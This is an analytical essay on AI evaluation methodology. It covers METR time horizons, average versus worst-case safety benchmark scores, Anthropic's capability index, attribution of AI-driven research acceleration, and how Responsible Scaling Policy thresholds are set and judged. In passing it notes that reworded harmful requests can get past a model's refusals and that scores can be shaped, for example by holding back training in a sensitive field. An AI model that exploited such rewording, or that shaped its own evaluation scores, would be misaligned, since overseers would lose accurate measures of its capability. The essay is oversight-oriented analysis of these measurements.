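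METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction. Its January 2026 update to the task suite supports this. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR also changed its testing software, but attributed only a small share of these shifts to that. It thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had updated the suite without rigid selection criteria.

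A headline result can depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the original suite, says that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best AI models of 2025 fell. It argues that one or two extra successes in that range would raise a horizon noticeably, and that because the task topics are public, a developer could gain by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. A developer could presumably also lower a score by holding back training in a sensitive field. The essay suggests that this may be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, most of which were cybersecurity contests, but offers no direct evidence.

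The essay also suggested that the steady exponential growth in horizons might be a product of the logistic curve. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied by fitting a deliberately crude straight-line relationship instead, and the growth was still exponential. Later work by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, supports the reply. It tested different treatments of the human completion times and found that the horizons' doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

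Individual horizons were much less stable in the same analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Decisions about human times alone can therefore raise a horizon by almost half or, with METR's noise correction, lower it by more than a third. The doubling time might also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test.

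A stable trend is useful for estimating how fast AI is improving, but much less useful for deciding whether one AI model has passed a fixed level. For example, if a safety framework set a limit at a 50% horizon of eight hours, Opus 4.6 would be well over it by METR's standard method and under it on the private tasks. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of AI progress depends on the trend instead, and requires further choices about which periods to compare.

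Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the same 228 tasks and 26 AI models as METR. They let the data determine how difficulty varies with the time a task takes people, instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty for AI models hardly rose across tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes. Some of the new estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall outside METR's original 95% intervals, contrary to METR's view that alternatives stay inside them.

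The flat stretch also means that raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes a much smaller improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on unseen tasks better than the shared-slope version on all 12 measures they used, although much of the gain came from the AI models in the affected range. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

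Nguyen and Fithian found another problem in the likelihood formula, which treats repeated attempts at a task as independent. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts in METR's data should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, so they gave repeated attempts less weight.

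METR has since extended its tests, in an update published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks give the curve more data where Opus 4.6 had little, but they are also the hardest to time. In the January suite, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

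### Average and worst case

Averaging also involves choices, including which kind of average to use. When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is 2 hours (the square root of 1 × 4) and the ordinary mean is 2.5. METR chose the geometric mean because completion times vary widely. One of its authors estimates that ordinary means would be about 25% longer.

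Choosing between an average and a worst case can make a larger difference. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website, built in September, that lets readers switch between the two. The site rates 18 AI models on 1,188 test items from 19 existing safety benchmarks. The items cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, the four risks that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts first. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

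Each item appears in several versions. The researchers vary the wording, tone and framing of a request, or ask the AI model to reconsider its answer. They also place the request in a realistic scenario with documents and work pressure. The average score combines the results from all versions. For the worst-case score, they average each item's lowest result over all items.

Suppose two AI models each face ten harmful requests, each in five versions. The first model gives unsafe help with one version of every request. The second gives unsafe help with every version of two requests and refuses every version of the other eight. Both models average 80% safe responses. The worst-case score, which judges each request by the model's worst response to it, is 0% for the first model and 80% for the second.

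All 18 AI models scored lower in the worst case, by between 14 and 37 points, and some changed places:

| AI model | Average | Worst case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | −14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 | −18.4 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.5 | 65.9 | −17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | −36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | −22.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B look equally safe on average, but Gemma is 14 points ahead in the worst case. A developer with a model like Llama would have a reason to publish the average, and every number in its report would be correct.

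The right score for a safety report depends on the threat. Someone who wants help with a weapon can reword a refused request until a version works, so the worst case is closer to what that person would get. The average is a better guide to errors in everyday use, where people ask once and aren't looking for a weakness. In capability tests, however, the cautious summary is the highest score, which Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview.

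Worst-case scores fall as testers add more versions of a request, just as best scores rise with more attempts. An AI model with an average score of 95 would have a worst-case score of about 60 across ten versions if its failures were independent. A grader's mistake or a badly reworded request can also produce an item's lowest result. When Emmerson and colleagues had a person check 96 of the altered requests, 83% still tested the same harm as the original, but only 67% of those about harmful manipulation did.

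Even the average depends on a choice of weights. The website gives the realistic scenarios half the weight and splits the other half among the four kinds of rewording, which gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 60.3. If each kind of rewording counted as much as the scenarios, the model would score about 65.5, because it did much worse in the scenarios than on reworded requests.

The website also lets readers decide how far an AI model's capability should count against it. It combines the safety score s with a capability score c, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

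score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

If one model scores 85 for safety and 50 for capability, and another scores 60 and 20, their ranking depends on w, the weight given to capability. At w = 0, only safety counts and the first model leads by 85 to 60. At w = 0.5, the second leads by about 69 to 65 because it is less able to do harm. The order changes at a weight of about 0.43, and no test result can determine the right weight.

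Emmerson and colleagues say that their scores cannot be used to certify any AI model as safe, and that experts may disagree about which benchmarks belong under which risk. Readers may miss these limits. In a survey of 21 people who had explored the website, 20 felt they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 felt they understood what the scores do not represent.

### Smoothing over time

An average over several months can hide a recent change. Suppose a developer records 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 8 safety incidents in six successive months. The developer could summarise these figures in several ways.

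| Summary | Incidents per month |
|---|---|
| Median of the six months | 1 |
| Mean of the six months | 2 |
| Mean of the last three months | 3.7 |
| Value of a fitted straight line in month six | 5.3 |
| Latest month | 8 |

A report of "an average of two incidents a month" would be accurate, but the latest month had eight. The longer the averaging period, the longer a real increase takes to show. If incidents continued at eight a month, the six-month mean would take another five months to reach eight.

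Smoothing is useful because monthly counts vary by chance, and a developer that reacted to every jump would raise many false alarms. But chance is an unlikely explanation for the eight incidents here. If incidents happened independently at a steady rate of two a month, a month with eight or more would occur only about once in 900 months. The incidents may not be independent, though. One fault might have caused all eight, and the developer could have repaired it before the next month began.

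The developer also has to decide whether to divide the number of incidents by how much people used the model. The count shows how much harm is occurring, while the rate shows whether the model has become less reliable. If incidents and use both quadrupled between the fifth and sixth months, the count rose but the rate did not change.

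## Measuring acceleration and attributing its cause

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on the pace of AI progress. The company introduced a way to measure that pace in its April system card for Mythos Preview.

### Combining benchmarks into one score

A benchmark stops registering progress once models score close to 100% on it. Anthropic therefore combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one index, adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Its standard formula is:

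expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Anthropic used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, but that is enough to place them on the scale.

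The method works badly when nearly all the benchmarks are too easy for a model. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a = 0.2, raising a model's capability from 150 to 155 lifts its score from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 165 to 170 lifts the score only from 95% to 98%. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its position on the scale is uncertain. In June, Anthropic put the model's best snapshot at 158.9, with a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8.

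Anthropic calculates these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The intervals are probably too narrow. For a simple average of independent scores, the spread across random 80% subsets is half the sampling error, and Anthropic doesn't mention correcting for this.

The intervals also leave out what Anthropic calls its greatest uncertainty, the choice of benchmarks. A different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. Anthropic used the benchmarks its staff regularly track and acknowledged that this is also a selection. Outsiders can apply the same method to public scores, but they will get different numbers. Anthropic's data and Epoch AI's overlap in only a few models and tests, so the company warns against comparing its index directly with the public one.

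### The slope ratio

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots its models' index scores against time. It uses each model's best configuration and leaves out any model that did not advance the company's own frontier. Only eight models remained up to Opus 4.6. Anthropic then picks one of them as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the earlier part of the record and another to the later part, and divides the slopes:

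slope ratio = points per year after the breakpoint / points per year before it

Anthropic tried three breakpoints and published the whole range of results. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the index rose 15.5 points per year before it and 28.8 points per year after it, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the rates were 15.7 and 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

A simplified example shows how much the breakpoint matters. Suppose a company's models have been improving by one point a month. It releases a model that scores 150, three months later one that scores 153, and then one that scores 161. The table gives the slope ratio for two breakpoints and two possible release dates for the last model.

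| Release of the last model | Breakpoint at the 153 model | Breakpoint at the 150 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months after the 153 model | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 months after the 153 model | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The last model is equally capable in all four cases. With the later breakpoint, only two models determine the late slope, and delaying the release by two months halves the ratio. Release dates are partly business decisions. Anthropic's staff had wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company published the card. An analyst could defend using either date, provided the older models were dated the same way.

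Anthropic tested the result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and described the slope ratio as relatively stable. A few pages later, it wrote that the size of the bend "varies significantly across dataset and methodological changes". It published no figures from these tests, so readers cannot tell which description is more accurate. It also refitted the index as it would have looked at each past release, to check whether every new model at first looks like a break in the trend, but did not report the result.

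Anthropic's threshold uses a factor of 2, and the published range runs from 1.86 to well above 2. Anthropic could have published only the more reassuring 1.86, but it accepted that its progress had accelerated and argued about the cause.

### Why the bend did not count as crossing the threshold

Anthropic's threshold concerns AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a speed-up caused by AI systems rather than by people, computing power or other factors. Anthropic wants to detect a dangerous feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A hiring spree or a new data centre would also trigger a threshold based on the overall pace of development.

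Outsiders can roughly measure how much a company's progress has sped up overall. There is a good reason to isolate AI's share of that acceleration, but that requires estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose progress runs at 2.4 times its old rate. If new staff, computing power and human ideas would have produced a factor of 1.6 without AI, then AI contributed a factor of 1.5. If they would have produced only 1.2, AI contributed a factor of 2.

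Anthropic holds that if the overall pace of progress shows no acceleration, it can be reasonably sure that AI is causing none. This inference could be wrong, because Anthropic itself expects diminishing returns to research effort. If people's progress is slowing because the easy ideas are gone, AI could double the pace they would have managed alone, and the trend could still look straight.

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace. It calls them independent, though most rely on reports from its own staff.

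The most direct evidence is that people made the advances behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic interviewed those involved, who confirmed that the weaker AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. The company concedes that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information, but other readers have to take its word.

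Anthropic also argues that the bend reflects its pace of development while it was building Mythos Preview, so any AI that contributed must have been an earlier model. Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in its successors. This reasoning is sound, and outsiders can check it without private data, but it shows only that the bend is not evidence that Mythos Preview sped up development. If earlier models had caused the bend, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold sooner than it thought. The argument also implies that the index can never detect a model's effect before that model is released.

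In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than claimed, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Outsiders cannot check these cases. Anthropic admits that it followed up only positive claims, so its checks could lower the estimate of AI's contribution but not raise it.

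The remaining reason is that Anthropic calculated that the productivity gain it observed among staff was far too small to double the pace of progress. Research does not necessarily speed up by the same factor as staff output. The company based its overall verdict mainly on its officer's judgement that the model could not replace senior researchers, even though METR criticised its February report for overlooking acceleration that occurs before full automation.

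### From productivity to progress

In a survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The geometric mean of their estimates was about 4x. Research progress also depends on computing power to test ideas at scale, so Anthropic adjusted this figure using an elasticity, which measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. It concluded that overall progress had sped up by less than 2x, and that reaching 2x would take a productivity uplift roughly ten times larger than it observed.

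Anthropic did not publish the elasticity in this card, nor in its cards for Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in July. A simple formula shows what its statement implies. It is an illustration, and Anthropic may use something more complicated:

progress = uplift^ε

Here ε is the elasticity. If doubling progress takes a 40-fold uplift, then ε = ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19.

| Elasticity ε | Progress with a 4-fold uplift | Uplift needed to double progress |
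|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 | about 40-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 10-fold |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4-fold |

If ε were 0.5, the same survey answers would imply that Anthropic's pace of progress had exactly doubled. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a 4-fold speed-up in labour would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.4. At that elasticity, Anthropic would need an uplift of less than 6, rather than 40, to double its pace.

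The elasticity matters more here than errors in the survey. Self-reported productivity is unreliable, but even if the true uplift were 8x instead of 4x, progress at ε = 0.19 would be only about 1.5 times as fast as with no uplift.

The shape of the formula is another choice. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company has found that people's review of code is now the constraint, because Claude writes code faster than staff can check it. The outlet reports that Anthropic sees this as an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor u and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

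overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/u)

For a 40-fold uplift to double the overall speed, s must be about 51%. With that share, a 4-fold uplift gives a speed-up of about 1.6, compared with 1.3 from the elasticity formula. Both results are consistent with everything Anthropic disclosed and fall below the threshold of 2, but 1.6 is much closer to it.

An elasticity as low as 0.19 is hard to reconcile with the speed-up of just under 2 that Anthropic estimated in the private version of its August risk report. At ε = 0.19, even a factor of 1.9 would require an uplift of about 30. Either the uplift had grown more than sevenfold since April, or Anthropic had come to think that progress responds more strongly to productivity, or it had used a different method to reach the August figure. A published elasticity would have let readers distinguish between these explanations.

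### Replies and later models

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, questioned whether there had been any acceleration worth explaining. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and compared Mythos Preview with other companies' models. On that scale, Mythos Preview broke the trend for Claude models but not for the industry. Earlier Claude models had consistently scored well below OpenAI's, and Mythos Preview scored slightly above them. Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis meant anything. Any such conversion may be imprecise because it depends on the few models and tests that the two indexes share.

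Even with a perfect conversion, the trend that matters depends on the concern. A company that catches up with its rivals does little to change how fast the most capable AI in the world is improving. But the company's own record is the better guide to a feedback loop inside it, because a loop could begin in a laboratory that is still behind. thezvi thinks Naam's comparison is meaningful but prefers to compare Claude with Claude, since Mythos Preview probably shares whatever weaknesses held back earlier Claude models on the public index. He accepts that the trend broke and attributes the break largely to size, because Mythos Preview is larger than the Opus models and Anthropic had learned how to make a model of that size useful.

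Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fits this explanation. In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic fitted a line with a slope of 13.6 points a year to its frontier models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the line, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months ahead. A general speed-up should have lifted both models. But the result is almost no evidence of how much Mythos Preview was helping Anthropic's research, because nine days is far too short for that help to show up in Opus 4.7.

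The slope of the old trend had also fallen, from 15.5 or 15.7 points a year in the first card to 13.6. Dividing April's late slope of 28.8 by 13.6 gives a ratio of 2.1 instead of 1.86. This mixes two versions of the index, and a proper refit might have changed the late slope too, but it shows that the lower ratio could easily have been above 2.

Mythos 5 followed in June with a score of 161.3, about 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview. Anthropic noted that both models were above the old trend by a similar amount, and concluded that the trend had shifted upward once and then continued at its former pace. If a feedback loop were compounding the gains, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend than Mythos Preview was.

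The scores weakly support this. Over two months, the old trend predicts a gain of about 2.5 points, the lower of April's two late slopes predicts 5, and the higher predicts more than 11. The observed gain of 2.4 points is good evidence against the highest rate, but it can't rule out the middle one, because each model's interval extends about 3 or 4 points either side of its score. The two models share benchmarks, so the gap between them may be more certain than either score.

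A two-piece line can't distinguish a single jump from a lasting increase in speed, since both make the later line steeper. If Opus 4.6 was on the old trend and both Mythos models were 5.8 points above that trend, a later line starting at Opus 4.6 would rise by about 31 points a year, and the slope ratio would be about 2.3, down from 4.3 but still above 2. In its discussion of Mythos 5, Anthropic gave no updated ratio and relied on the distance from the old trend. That was probably the better test, but the company adopted it only after it had the first result.

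METR also tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Anthropic quotes METR's finding that the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. METR could not use these tasks to establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities, and it relied partly on further evidence from Anthropic.

In July, Opus 5 scored 162.1, nominally the highest result yet, although its interval of 158.0 to 167.3 overlaps almost entirely with that of Mythos 5. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as not having advanced the frontier, so it left the slope ratios unchanged. Anthropic could have included the model under the rule in the April card, which refers only to whether a model advances the frontier. But Opus 5 scored only 0.8 points more than Mythos 5 after six weeks, about half the gain the old trend predicts. Including it would have made the bend look smaller, so leaving it out did not hide any acceleration.

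The explanation based on size fits Opus 5 less well. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were both on the trend and that Opus 5 was the first Opus model above it, so a separate chart of Opus models would show a new jump. Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive and did not interpret the score as a further change in slope. Its internal measures showed no sudden change when Opus 5 arrived.

Those internal measures combine estimates of productivity with data on how staff use AI and how much they produce. Anthropic publishes only some of them, for competitive reasons. In June, Anthropic described AI's contribution as "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, and in July it dropped the word "well". Neither card gives the numbers behind these descriptions. The April card's description of the threshold does not require the doubling to be "sustained".

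### How much of its research Claude leads

In September, Anthropic published a more direct measure of AI's role in its work, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI leads and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

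According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate how automated its internal work was. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

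The model's ratings could be too high or too low. The distinction between AL3 and AL4 depends on whether Claude worked from a general instruction or followed a person's detailed plan. Anthropic's staff had found this hard to determine in the spring, when apparent discoveries by Mythos Preview turned out to be someone else's ideas that it had carried out. If people rerated a random sample of the tasks without seeing the model's answers, the rate of agreement would show how reliable the 26% figure is.

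A scale with steps can also make gradual change look sudden. thezvi quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says that if AI improves steadily and a test of hacking ability counts only tasks above some level of difficulty, the score can leap from 0% to 100%. Similarly, if much of Anthropic's work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of it to AL4.

In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The index measures who does the work rather than how fast it advances, which is what the threshold concerns. Suppose the tasks Claude leads go ten times as fast, the 10% of work below AL3 goes no faster, and the remaining 64% goes 1.3 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the work as a whole then goes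 1.6 times as fast, or 2.2 times as fast if the 64% goes twice as fast. The index would be the same in both cases, and neither estimate accounts for time researchers spend waiting for computing power.

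## Setting thresholds and deciding whether they are crossed

After measuring a capability, a developer has to decide whether the result calls for stronger safeguards. This involves setting a threshold, choosing which statistic to compare with it, deciding what to do when the evidence is unclear, and deciding whether the threshold can change after results come in. Any of these choices can change the decision even if the test scores stay the same.

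### Estimates and upper bounds

Suppose a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards if a model completes a dangerous task in more than 5% of attempts. A developer runs 50 attempts, and the model fails every one. The natural estimate of its success rate is 0%, which meets the limit easily. But a model that occasionally succeeds can also fail 50 times in a row by chance. If the true rate is p, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

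p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

The model therefore meets the 5% limit if the developer uses the estimate, but not if the developer uses the upper bound.

A developer could also assume that a model is below the limit until the evidence proves otherwise. The developer would then declare the limit crossed only if the lower bound, the smallest rate that is plausible given the results, exceeded 5%. The table compares the three rules on the same 50 attempts.

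| Rule | Results that count as below the 5% limit |
|---|---|
| The upper bound must be under 5% | none |
| The estimate must be under 5% | 0 to 2 successes |
| The lower bound must be over 5% to count as a crossing | 0 to 5 successes |

Under the most lenient rule, a model that succeeded in 10% of its attempts would count as below a 5% limit. To count a model as below that limit under the strictest rule, the developer would need at least 59 attempts with no successes, or 93 with only one, so 50 attempts could not be enough.

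The choice of bound determines the burden of proof, since using the upper bound requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough, while using the lower bound requires somebody to show that it is dangerous. The strict upper-bound rule also raises false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 attempts, which would leave the developer unable to clear it at that stage. More attempts reduce this problem, but each one takes a biologist 16 hours.

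An upper bound also accounts only for chance variation between attempts at one task with one set of prompts and tools. A model that failed all 59 attempts might succeed with a better scaffold.

Anthropic compares different statistics with its thresholds in different tests. It uses the mean number of critical failures in the virus-protocol trial. It treats the median score from its expert panel as a signal of CB-1 capability, but for the more dangerous CB-2 level it looks for the top score from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three. In a trial where biologists planned a catastrophic scenario, one credible plan made with substantial help from the model would have been enough to cross the threshold.

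Another test, run with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, required models to predict how well RNA sequences would work and to design better ones. Anthropic set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of 57 human participants and the best participant's score, and compared both with the model's mean score over eight attempts. Mythos Preview passed the lower threshold on both parts of the test but did not pass the higher one on either. The higher threshold is especially hard to pass because it compares the model's average with the best human score. Some of Mythos Preview's individual attempts came much closer to the top human prediction score than earlier models had, so the result would have looked more alarming if Anthropic had used the model's best attempt instead of its average.

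### What a narrow crossing means

On the first virology task, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, on either side of Anthropic's 0.80 threshold. In the February card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic had treated a score below 0.50 as ruling out the capability that called for ASL-3 safeguards, the company's protections against misuse and theft. A score above 0.80 counted towards ruling the capability in, and anything in between required more evaluation. By April, Anthropic had stopped emphasising the terms "rule-out" and "rule-in" and was describing 0.80 as a "benchmark of notable capability".

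Neither score was decisive by itself. Anthropic said in February that the cutoff for each test is a reference point, and that its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide based on all the evidence. It gave both models safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3.

Earlier results are another reason to give the crossing little weight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.89 on the same task and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0.845, both above the threshold and higher than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 scored below the threshold, although it did better than both older models across Anthropic's biology tests as a whole. Since scores vary this much between models, a gap of 0.02 is very weak evidence that Mythos Preview could do something Opus 4.6 could not.

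When a developer treats a threshold as a reference point, one noisy test doesn't decide a release. But even an outsider who knows the threshold and the score can't predict what the developer will do.

### Moving a line between models

The February card also changed the threshold for the virus-protocol trial, in which fewer critical failures mean a more capable model. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 failures out of 18 as an important signal, but it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, which met neither threshold. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but was far from the new one.

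Anthropic had a good reason for the change. Any one of the 18 failures would ruin the whole procedure, so a protocol with four of them does not produce a virus. This argument is stronger if the threshold marks the dangerous capability itself than if it is an early warning, which should be crossed while the model still makes serious mistakes.

The timing suggests that Anthropic did not change the threshold to accommodate Mythos Preview. It published the new threshold in early February, before it gave staff wide access to the model. In April, however, it reported the result only against the new threshold, so readers would have had to find the older card to learn that Mythos Preview had passed the original one.

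Developers also struggle to decide how far below a dangerous capability to set an early warning. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold buffer for further growth in the scale of its models. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It relied on observation and rough forecasts instead, and amended the policy to note the problem.

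### From rule-out tests to one officer's judgement

Until February 2026, Anthropic's lower threshold for automated research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. To rule this out, the company used a set of research tasks, including the kernel task, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them.

A developer whose model passes a rule-out test could treat the threshold as crossed until better evidence arrives, or it could look for other evidence that the model falls short. Anthropic did the latter with Opus 4.6 and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Even so, it mostly acted as if the model had. It wrote the report on sabotage risk that a crossing would have required, and it already had the required security in place.

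The other evidence was mainly a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of work on tools and scaffolding would more likely than not make Opus 4.6 able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of the five who said yes had given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the company reported the result as 0 out of 16.

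Clarifying contradictory answers is reasonable, but the card mentions follow-up only with people who said yes, which can only lower the number of yeses. Some of the 11 who said no might have been imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic's. Even at face value, 0 out of 16 is weak evidence about the wider staff. If the 16 were a random sample, up to 17% of their colleagues could plausibly have said yes.

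Anthropic repeated the survey for Mythos Preview with 18 people.

| Answer | Opus 4.6 (16 people) | Mythos Preview (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Can already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Could probably do so after three months of work on tools | 3 | 4, who gave it a 50% chance |
| Total "yes" answers after follow-up | 0 | no follow-up |

This time Anthropic did not follow up with the people who said yes, but it wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall after a clarifying dialogue, as they had for the previous model. Publishing the raw answers was the less flattering choice, though by saying this Anthropic encouraged readers to discount them. The raw counts barely differ between the two models, although Anthropic considered Mythos Preview far more capable, which suggests that 16 or 18 answers to such a vague question can't measure progress.

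The April verdict rested mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, formed by talking to staff and watching how research was going, that Mythos Preview could not replace senior researchers. Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to illustrate this. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which a user found four separate factual errors, some of them after asking for the facts to be checked. In another, it gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own software works, when a single test would have settled the question. Anthropic found these examples by searching internal complaints, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model fails.

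Anthropic admits that it is difficult to show outsiders the basis for this judgement. It says Mythos Preview does very well at any task clear enough to serve as a test, and that the model's remaining weaknesses lie in taste, priorities and long, ambiguous projects. This is a believable explanation of why tests can no longer settle the question, but it leaves a company officer to decide whether the company has crossed its own threshold, on grounds that nobody outside can check.

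### Changes to the wording

Anthropic changed its definition of the threshold while the tests for it were becoming less useful. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the ETO AGORA database of AI policies, contains an early wording, and Anthropic's own log and documents contain the later ones.

| Version | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| Before March 2025 | AI can automate an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically accelerate "effective scaling" (growth in computing power combined with better algorithms) |
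| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two conditions, now separate thresholds with separate safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, with a cost limit of five times that of people and detailed conditions for a doubling |

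Replacing an entire research staff is a much higher bar than replacing one junior member. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extreme. A company whose models could replace all its researchers would already be well into that loop, so any early warning has to come from the doubling condition, which is harder to measure.

The February rewrite loosened Anthropic's policy on automated research but tightened it elsewhere by making a different threshold easier to reach. That threshold covers models with enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic describes it as similar in spirit to the old entry-level threshold and believes that several of its past models meet it. The company accepted that Mythos Preview meets it too, and published a separate assessment of the risk.

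Version 3.1 took effect five days before the Mythos Preview card. Readers had pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling either what AI can do in a given time or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified that it meant the former and said that this did not significantly change the policy. But the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported with Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold only if Anthropic had meant the latter.

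Anthropic's explanation is still plausible. In the February survey, the median respondent estimated that Opus 4.6 had already doubled productivity. If that were enough to meet the threshold, Anthropic would have adopted a threshold that its current model had already reached, which it probably didn't intend. But staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for five weeks when the clarification took effect, so outsiders can't assume that Anthropic fixed the wording before it knew the model.

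Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses an example to explain what doubling the pace of progress means. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 9-fold. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The new pace must also be at least double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. If those rates were 14 and 18 points a year on a capability index, the new pace would have to be at least 36 points a year.

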